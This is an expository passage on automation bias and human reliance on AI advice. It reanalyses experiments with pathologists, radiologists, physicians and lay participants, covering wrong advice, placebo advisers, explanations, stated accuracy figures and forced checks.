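Players clicked closest to the accurate tool's recommendations. With the low-accuracy tool, the average distance was about 16 squares after the first few clicks, roughly the distance between two random points on the map. Solans and colleagues conclude that players largely ignored the low-accuracy tool. Distance is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a player who never looked at the recommendations would still end up near the accurate tool's choices after finding the oil alone. The scores are better evidence, because players would have done far worse than 70 if they had copied the low-accuracy tool and would not have gained from the accurate one if they had ignored all advice.

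After the game, however, most players gave the tool between 20 and 30 points out of 40 on a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. The median differed by less than 5 points between the three levels of accuracy, although high ratings were more common for the better tools. Solans and colleagues infer that users may fail to detect a malfunctioning tool. Their click data are evidence against this, at least for a game in which each result appears immediately and neighbouring squares have similar yields. An organisation that relied on a satisfaction survey could miss that its staff had already learned to adjust their use of a tool to its accuracy.

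The experiment also varied the tool's bias. Some players had a tool that looked only for oil and ignored the cost of drilling in forest, and the researchers told them so. This made little difference to their scores, which fell from 75 to 74 per click when the cost of drilling there was low and from 74 to 71 when it was high. The larger drop was not statistically significant, and the paper's discussion reports it in the opposite direction. Players could correct for the bias because they knew about it and could see the forest on the map.

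### Expectations when nobody sees the results

Most users of risk scores don't see results quickly and have no researcher to tell them the right answer. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested people without such feedback, using transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts, guessed who was telling the truth in each, and then saw an AI's guesses. They could keep their own guess or switch to the AI's, and they earned three dollars if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

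The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%), depending on the group. Chance is one in three, so none of the advisers was an exact placebo, but the 40% adviser came closest. The 20% adviser was worse than chance, so participants could do slightly better than guessing by choosing one of the two contestants it did not pick, each of whom had a 40% chance of being the honest one. Half of the participants read the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

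| Accuracy of the AI | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The switching figures are shares of all transcripts. When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected every version to get about three of the five right. Other participants gave the same estimate before seeing any of the AI's guesses. This estimate was correct for the best version, but it made people trust the worst one too much, and their accuracy fell below what they had achieved alone.

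These participants had almost no way to tell how accurate their adviser was. They identified the honest contestant only 35% of the time, barely better than chance. If errors are independent and wrong guesses fall evenly on the other two contestants, someone with that accuracy should agree with the 20% adviser on about 33% of transcripts and with the 60% adviser on about 34%. Participants could not have detected that difference by counting agreements over five transcripts.

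Each adviser came with its own five transcripts, which is a flaw in the comparison between advisers. Participants' unaided accuracy was 28% on the worst adviser's set, compared with 41% and 37% on the others. The comparison between people with and without the disclosed information avoids this problem because both groups read the same transcripts. Disclosure reduced switching to the two weaker advisers and left it about the same for the best one.

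Even then, people used the best adviser too little. Participants who are right 37% of the time should switch to the answer of an adviser that is right 60% of the time whenever they disagree with it, unless they have good reason to think a particular guess of their own is better. Under the same assumptions, they disagreed with it on about two thirds of the transcripts, but after reading its accuracy they switched on only 23% of all transcripts. Overconfidence probably explains part of this, because they put their own chance of being right at about 60%, so the AI seemed no better than they were.

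### When agreement is a usable cue

In other experiments, people seem to have judged advisers without any feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 participants two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which contained more. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep each person right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants heard one of four recorded advisers and could revise their answer and their confidence in it. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

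Each adviser gave advice about 100 times. In the group without feedback, the 80% advisers changed people's confidence more than the 60% advisers did (p = 0.01). Trust ratings also favored the 80% advisers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, though with only 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one.

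The evidence from people's changes in confidence is weaker than it looks. As in the comparison of an accurate robot with a random one, the 80% advisers may have had more influence only because they disagreed mostly with wrong answers. If people were gradually learning who was reliable, we might also expect influence to change over the session. It did not change significantly, although people may have learned very early. The trust ratings avoid the first problem, but in the group without feedback they only weakly suggest that people could tell the advisers apart.

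Learning was at least possible in this task. By the agreement formula given earlier, someone who is right 71% of the time should agree with an 80% adviser in 62 of 100 trials and with a 60% adviser in 54. A person who counted agreements perfectly would rank such a pair correctly in almost nine sessions out of ten. Participants also heard all the advisers in the same session, so they could compare them directly, which the judge with a single tool cannot do.

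People can learn more from whether an adviser agrees with them if they take their own confidence into account. Suppose a participant is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees. If her confidence is accurate, the adviser has a 20% chance of being right. If she is only 55% sure, the adviser has a 45% chance, and she learns almost nothing about its quality from the disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people adjust their trust more after confident answers than after guesses.

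Suppose a participant feels certain about half of her answers, and is right on 90% of those and 52% of the rest. She will agree with the adviser who is 80% accurate on 74% of the certain answers, and with the one who is 60% accurate on 58%. On the uncertain answers the figures are 51% and 50%, so nearly all the information about which adviser is better comes from the answers she is sure of. Her confidence can also show her that an adviser is more accurate than she is, which she couldn't learn from simply counting agreements, because even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 71% of the time.

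Comparing the AI's answers with her own helps a person judge the AI only if her answers are better than chance and her confidence tracks her accuracy. Both conditions held in the dot task, but neither held well in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Their participants were right on about half of the questions, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They would have learned little from the comparison even if the number of agreements had not been fixed. The participants who tried to spot liars had much the same problem. This is a simple explanation for the apparent conflict between these studies, although the tasks also differed in length and in the kind of advice.

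Agreement is also misleading when people share an adviser's mistakes, as with the judge and the tool that flags tattoos. Pescetelli and Yeung ran two further experiments in which advisers' answers were no longer independent of the participants' own. They report that participants who got no feedback then judged advisers differently from those who did, in the ways we would expect if people without feedback rely on agreement.

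A high accuracy rate is not always the best sign of a useful adviser either. In the dots experiment, one of the 60% advisers sounded sure on half of its trials and was always right on those. When it sounded unsure, it was wrong four times out of five. A listener who followed its advice when it sounded sure and did the opposite when it sounded unsure would have been right 90% of the time, more often than either of the 80% advisers. A user who tracks only overall accuracy would rank this adviser below both.

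Numerical advice gives users more evidence of its quality than advice that only picks between two answers. Jones and colleagues describe the task used by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people estimated the dates of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. People could adapt to the adviser's quality without feedback. They may have noticed that an adviser gave very wide ranges, or dated the American constitution to 1450. An estimate of 1778 might have raised their trust, because it was close to the date they half remembered. An answer of "left" or "right" can't be absurd in this way. A risk score of 10 for a shoplifter with no record would look absurd, but a user who only half remembers how such cases usually end has little basis for judging a 6.

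## Experiments in which professionals receive wrong advice

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the questions they answered, so they had little basis for rejecting bad advice. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans should be better able to notice when a tool has misread one. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

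### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how people use automated aids in the cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and others later asked whether crews make fewer automation-bias errors than individuals, and distinguished errors of omission from errors of commission, both described earlier.

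Two reviews shaped later work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained automation bias mainly through attention, arguing that people who take a tool's output as reliable stop looking for other information. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of clinical tools and listed possible causes, including inexperience, trust in the system and mental workload. Busy clinicians may not have time to check the advice, and those who trust the tool more than their own judgment should be more likely to defer to it.

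These explanations make different predictions. If people follow wrong advice because their attention lapses, they should look less closely at a case when the tool gives the all-clear. If they do it to save effort, they should follow the tool more when they are short of time. If they do it out of deference, experts should follow the tool less than beginners.

Goddard and colleagues also proposed a measure that many later studies use, the rate of *negative consultations*, in which a clinician starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. They found rates of 6% to 11% across medical specialties. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely, which would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%.

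### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists and most with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a real AI system. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

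Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample because some genetic tests require a minimum. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, wrong advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct first answer. Correct advice fixed a wrong first answer in another 29.

The AI reduced the mean error of the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But when people crossed the decision threshold to agree with the AI, they went from a correct decision to a wrong one more often than the reverse. This can happen because correcting an estimate from 70% to 55% greatly reduces the error without changing the decision, while a small error that moves an estimate from 23% to 27% changes it.

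The 7% figure doesn't measure how well pathologists resist wrong advice, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was initially wrong. In those cases, wrong advice could not overturn a correct answer. If the AI had been wrong and the pathologist initially right in, say, 100 of the 560 cases, the 38 reversals would mean that pathologists gave way 38% of the time. A rate of this type also depends on how often each tool is wrong, so it means little that 7% falls within Goddard's range.

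The pathologists also did not make a second set of estimates without the AI. Someone who puts a sample at 24% one day might put it at 27% two weeks later for no particular reason. If the new estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold and the AI's is too, the change counts as automation bias. Some of the 29 corrections could also have happened by chance.

This gap in the design also affects the evidence for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's prediction, with a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists thus seem to have given bad advice less weight but been unable to ignore it.

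However, the AI's prediction would have received some weight even if no pathologist had seen it. A pathologist's two estimates are both imprecise readings of the same slide, so any prediction related to the true percentage will help to predict the second estimate, even when the first is known. The contrast between good and bad advice has a similar problem. The AI is most likely to beat a first estimate that was unusually far off, and a second look would tend to improve such an estimate even without advice.

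Time pressure gives the effort explanation some support. Participants had only ten seconds in half of the trials, and in those trials their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the countdown, but the average error was larger with it (28 percentage points against 19).

### Radiologists and the value of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

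| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with readings made without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. We therefore don't know how much of the 60-percentage-point difference for inexperienced radiologists in the first row was caused by wrong suggestions. We also don't know how many correct first judgements the radiologists gave up, or whether they had formed any before they saw the suggestion.

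The 60-point gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose the two sets of images were equally difficult and inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of them correctly on their own. Right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If their unaided accuracy was 40%, the rise would have been 40 points and the fall 20.

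Very experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, and no worse when it was right. In the terms used earlier, their discrimination was better. If they had only been more reluctant to accept suggestions, they would also have rejected more of the good ones. But when the suggestion was wrong, even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

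A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings at each level, one unusually independent expert could account for much of this pattern.

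More experienced pathologists also relied less on the advice. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Only two participants were in the lowest band. The measure combines good and bad advice, so it can't show whether experienced pathologists were better at choosing which advice to follow or just changed their answers less. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dreiseitl and Binder, who found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a tool disagreed.

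These results fit the idea that people defer when they trust the tool more than themselves. But attention matters too, especially for errors of omission. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixated less often and for less time in those cases, which gave them less chance to use their expertise.

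### Doctors with faulty diagnostic advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without an AI prediction, which gave a baseline for accuracy that the mammography experiment lacked.

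Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with an explanation of each, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A tool that behaved like the standard model for 72% of patients and like a biased one for the other 28% would therefore leave average accuracy unchanged. These figures measure changes in overall accuracy, not how often a prediction changed a clinician's diagnosis, because clinicians did not first diagnose each case alone.

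Some explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians could in principle have spotted the bias from these explanations, but those who saw them still lost accuracy.

Training in how AI works might protect doctors against wrong advice better than medical experience alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each doctor worked through six invented cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the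 six recommendations.

Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the altered ones. They also put the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% against 76.1%). If the three unaltered recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores came entirely from the other three cases, where the gap was about 23 points. That average covers all the doctors, but only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

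These doctors were vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. It also had no group working without advice, so the gap, as in the mammography experiment, includes the benefit that the comparison group got from correct recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 doctors, also used planted errors and tested a warning display, which raised scores by 7.6 points.

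### Separating harm from benefit

A study can separate the effects of good and bad advice only if it records each person's first answer, the tool's answer and the final answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all three for 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. After each first answer, they saw a language model's answer alongside passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

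Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out where the improvement came from.

| First answer | Tool's answer | Decisions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 corrected |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 became wrong |
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 became wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | None corrected |

Right advice added 110 correct answers (14.9 percentage points), and wrong advice removed 17 (2.3 points). Physicians also abandoned six correct answers that matched the tool's advice, a loss of 0.8 points. The net gain was therefore 11.8 points.

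The harm looks small as a share of all decisions, but physicians who were right and received wrong advice followed it 35% of the time (17 of 48). The overall harm was small mainly because such cases were rare. If the tool had been wrong more often, the same physicians would have been misled far more often. Comparing the 2.3% here with the 7% among pathologists is therefore a poor way to judge which group is more gullible.

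Like the pathologists, these physicians did not make a second attempt without the tool, so they may have corrected some errors just by thinking again. The last row of the table suggests that this effect was small. If thinking again often fixed mistakes, the physicians should have corrected at least a few of the 44 errors that the tool did not help with, though its wrong answers may have kept them from doing so.

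### When following wrong advice is reasonable

To follow a tool's correct advice and reject its wrong advice, a physician needs some way to tell them apart. Suppose she is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the tool is right on 90, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 questions, of which the tool will be right on 18 and she on 8. If she can't tell which are which, her best policy is to follow the tool on all 26, which will make her right on 90 questions instead of 80.

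She will also have given up every correct answer that the tool contradicted. Chanda and colleagues describe automation bias as adopting nearly all correct advice and resisting almost no wrong advice, and her record fits that description exactly. Yet she would be less accurate if she kept her own answer more often. The number of correct answers that someone gives up is therefore not enough to show that they are biased.

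By the same reasoning, the physicians in the dermatology study relied on the tool too little, on average. If they had copied it every time, they would have been right on 644 of the 736 questions (87.5%) instead of 608. They would have lost all 48 correct answers in the table's second row but gained all 171 corrections in the first.

Their one clue was whether the cited passages seemed to support the tool's answer. Among the 219 decisions in which exactly one of the two was right, the clue worked as follows.

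| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed supportive | Physicians switched in 93 of 121 cases | Physicians gave way in 15 of 23 cases |
| No passage seemed supportive | Physicians switched in 17 of 50 cases | Physicians gave way in 2 of 25 cases |

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger in the first row, where physicians who saw apparent support for a wrong answer usually gave up a right one. But the tool was right in 84% of the disagreements where support seemed present, so a physician who knew only that would have been sensible to follow it. In the second row, physicians kept 23 of their 25 correct answers, which looks safer, but they also passed up 33 corrections. Even without apparent support, the tool was right twice as often as they were.

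Physicians could not have known these rates, because they never learned which answers were correct. They might also have had good reasons to feel sure of some answers. The calculation shows that many of their mistakes are what we would expect from people with imperfect information who use an accurate tool. It also explains part of the effect of experience, because a beginner who is often wrong should defer more than an expert, and will therefore sometimes follow wrong advice.

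The mammography results only partly fit this account. After ten correct suggestions in a row, it was reasonable to expect the eleventh to be correct too. But copying all of the next 40 suggestions would have made 70% of ratings correct. The percentages in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists averaged only about 62%, because they also gave wrong ratings for about a fifth of the images with correct suggestions. They often departed from the tool's suggestions, but apparently not when doing so would have helped.

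In the experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians' reliance on the models went further beyond what was reasonable. Clinicians were less accurate with the biased models than they had been alone, and those who saw explanations had evidence of the problem on the screen. A clinician who expects an ordinary model may be right to give its first few predictions some weight. Continuing to do so is harder to defend when the explanation shows that the model based a diagnosis of a lung or heart condition on bone density. Still, the display counts as evidence only if the clinician understands it and has time to think about it.

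The pathologists' 38 losses against 29 gains could also point to excessive reliance, but without a second unaided reading for comparison, the difference is too small to tell. The eye-tracking results give clearer reason for concern. The argument for deferring assumes that the person's own judgement stays as good as before and that she weighs it against the tool's. If she looks less carefully because the tool has found nothing, she has less evidence of her own to weigh, and she and the tool together may miss cancers that she would have caught alone.

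### Single errors and worthless tools

In nearly all of these experiments, the tool was useful most of the time or the researchers had presented it as credible. Participants had to notice that a particular answer was wrong, but nobody asked them to judge whether the whole tool was worthless, and no group received random advice for comparison. The dermatologists, for instance, did not know that the researchers had included questions the tool got wrong, and they received no feedback.

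If they had treated a placebo's advice the same way, they would have become less accurate. Suppose physicians who are right 71% of the time receive random answers to yes-or-no questions. They still accept right advice in 64% of the cases where they began wrong, and wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they began right. In 100 cases, they would correct about 9 errors and lose about 12 right answers. Their accuracy would fall to about 68%, even though they rejected most of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

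They might not keep those habits with a placebo, because professionals might notice one sooner than lay people do. On a question with four options, randomly chosen advice matches anyone's answer 25% of the time, or on about 4 of 16 questions. The real tool's advice matched the physicians' answers on at least 10 of 16 on average, so a physician who kept count would probably become suspicious of a placebo within a single session.

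## Experiments on explanations, accuracy statements and forced checks

The dermatology tool displayed passages from medical sources so that physicians could judge its answers. Other designers add reasons, accuracy figures, warnings or compulsory pauses. Any of these can change how much people rely on a tool without helping them use it better. Suppose people accept 80% of a tool's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and an added explanation raises these figures to 90% and 70%. The tool has become more persuasive, but the gap between the two figures is still 20 points, so people are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

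A feature added to a tool can help people recognise a placebo only if the same feature could not easily be added to a placebo. An accuracy statement alone does not meet this condition, because anyone can print "87% accurate" beside a random number.

### Empty reasons and random highlighting

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had just five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

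In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a note that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median answer to all five questions about trust was 4 with empty explanations, while without explanations it was 3 on four of them.

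The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four out of ten people did in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a difference of four to none could be chance (p is about 0.09). The empty explanation also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which may have persuaded people more than the empty reason did. The salad also wasn't clearly wrong advice, because the mother would accept it if the alternatives were much worse for her diet. The experiment therefore suggests that empty reasons raise trust, and perhaps reliance, but it can't separate reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice.

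In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Half were invented, and people working alone got 51% right, which is no better than chance. A simple model got 87% right. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. People who saw only the model's prediction got 61.9% right, which implies that they agreed with it on about 65% of reviews. Agreement rose to 78.7% when the display also highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the model, and to 73.4% when it highlighted random words instead. Random highlighting therefore produced more than half of the increase.

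With real highlighting, participants got 72.5% of the reviews right. If r is the share of right verdicts they followed and w the share of wrong ones, then

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 and 0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725

This gives r = 79% and w = 74%. The highlighting mostly made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the model was usually right. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between r and w with real highlighting, but did find one with random highlighting (p = 0.015). Random highlighting can't show which verdicts are wrong, so that difference must come from people's own reading of the reviews or from chance.

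Explanations can lower trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a program's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, although the program deserved trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier whose explanations made little sense to humans, whatever accuracy they had observed. A validated tool that uses unfamiliar cues could therefore look worse than a placebo that gives sensible-sounding reasons.

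Part of the disagreement may come from what users expect. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a working E-meter, the mood gauge that had earlier moved at random. One version coloured each word by the mood the model associated with it. The colours made the meter seem more accurate to some people and less accurate to others. Springer and Whittaker conclude that the colours reassured people who had expected a different reading, while people who already thought they understood the meter noticed its flaws.

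### Explanations that make checking cheap

A line drawn through a maze shows whether a suggested exit is right, because anyone can see if the line crosses a wall, whereas a highlighted word in a hotel review does not show whether the review is genuine. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used explanations that people could check in this way in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

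The highlighted path made no measurable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by the effort each strategy takes and the benefit it brings. A person can accept the tool's answer without effort, solve the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Checking is attractive only when it takes much less effort than solving and a right answer is worth that effort. The table gives a simplified version with invented effort values. In it, the tool is right 80% of the time, and people who check or solve never make mistakes. If a check shows that the answer is wrong, they solve the maze themselves.

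| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path (solving costs 30 cents of effort, checking 2) | 40 | 20 | **42** |
| Hard maze, written path (solving costs 30, checking 10) | **40** | 20 | 34 |
| Easy maze (solving and checking cost 1 each) | 40 | **49** | 48.8 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, reward of 1 cent | **0.8** | −29 | −7 |

The figures are the average reward minus the cost of effort, in cents, with a reward of 50 cents in the first three rows. In the top row, checking earns 50 − 2 − 0.2 × 30 = 42. The explanation changes the best choice only in that row. In the easy maze people do as well by solving it themselves, and with a tiny reward they do best by accepting whatever the tool suggests. Some people mind effort more than others, so in practice over-reliance shifts gradually. It fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the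 bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50. In another experiment, participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to work with the highlighted path than with the written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured reliance on the AI's wrong answers and did not report reliance on its right ones in the same way. But the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. Since the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, any loss of accuracy on the mazes it got right must have been less than a quarter of the gain on those it got wrong. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong, although the accuracy analysis was exploratory.

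Fifteen people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong answers. But a program that can recognise an illegal move could reject the answer itself, so this display is a poor model for real tools.

Mazes are unusually easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. A court form might list two missed court dates as the reason for a score of 7. The judge can check those dates in the record, but this doesn't tell her whether the defendant will appear next time. A placebo could print the same two dates beside a random score. It would be easier to detect in the maze, because a tool that picked exits at random would have to draw a path through a wall about three times in four.

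Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs with an AI's help. Participants recognised the AI's mistakes better when it showed similar meals as examples, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed the ingredients it had identified.

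### Accuracy figures and who vouches for them

An accuracy figure can help a user decide how much to rely on a tool overall, but it can't show which answers are wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments on whether lay people respond to such figures. The experiments measured how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed in use affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. The count of changed predictions measures overall reliance and doesn't separate following right advice from following wrong advice.

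Users who can't tell a validated tool from a placebo lack a true figure for its accuracy. Such figures helped in the lie-detection experiment, where people switched less often to the two weaker advisers when they knew how accurate these were. But instead of deciding whether to trust the tool, users given a figure have to decide whether to trust whoever measured it.

Suppose a judge thinks a new tool is equally likely to be validated or a placebo, and the seller's brochure lists it as "87% accurate". If sellers make such claims for 90% of validated tools and 60% of placebos, the claim raises the chance that the tool is validated only from 50% to 60%. If the figure comes from an independent office that would approve 90% of validated tools but only 5% of placebos, the chance rises to about 95%. The judge sees the same number in both cases, and she also needs the base rate to interpret it.

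People may misread an accuracy figure even when they believe it. Lai and Tan told some participants that a model was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time, although its verdicts stayed the same. People followed it slightly less as the claimed accuracy fell. But even those who read "50%" followed it significantly more than people who read no figure, although a model with that accuracy is a placebo. When the display added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10 percentage points, to roughly the level without any figure. Participants were guessing themselves, so they had little to lose by following a model no better than chance, but that doesn't explain why they followed it more when they saw a poor figure than when they saw none.

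Clearer wording may not be enough in other tasks. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

### Telling users about a tool's limits

A single accuracy figure doesn't show when a tool fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people trust a tool more appropriately when they learn about its weaknesses. Their 418 participants, a representative sample of the UK, saw a model's verdicts on 15 photographs of skin marks that could be melanoma. Each verdict came with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Some saw no examples in the introduction, and others saw examples of confident verdicts,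 unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the verdict.

Participants rated their trust in each verdict and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings and estimates were from six benchmarks, such as the model's actual accuracy on the cases. The group that had learned about the limits differed from the group without examples on three benchmarks for the trust ratings and four for the accuracy estimates. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect after the researchers adjusted for people's background, including how trusting they were to begin with. Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples also made no difference.

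Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which marks were cancerous and couldn't judge that well themselves. The set of verdicts a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, but only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings. Ventura and colleagues suggest, based on the 31% figure, that people noticed how good their own set was. That figure may be misleading, because the benchmark differs between sets, so the distance from it would vary even if everyone gave every verdict a rating of 70.

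The experiment did not ask participants to make a diagnosis, so it did not measure reliance on right or wrong advice. It also showed them pictures they could not alter. A user who could rotate a photograph and see the score jump from 20 to 90 would have direct evidence against the tool, like the user who enters the same file twice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The best-known test of them is a 2021 experiment led by Zana Buçinca. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe one such feature that makes users wait before they see the AI's explanation. Ventura and colleagues describe another that makes users commit to their own answer before they see the advice.

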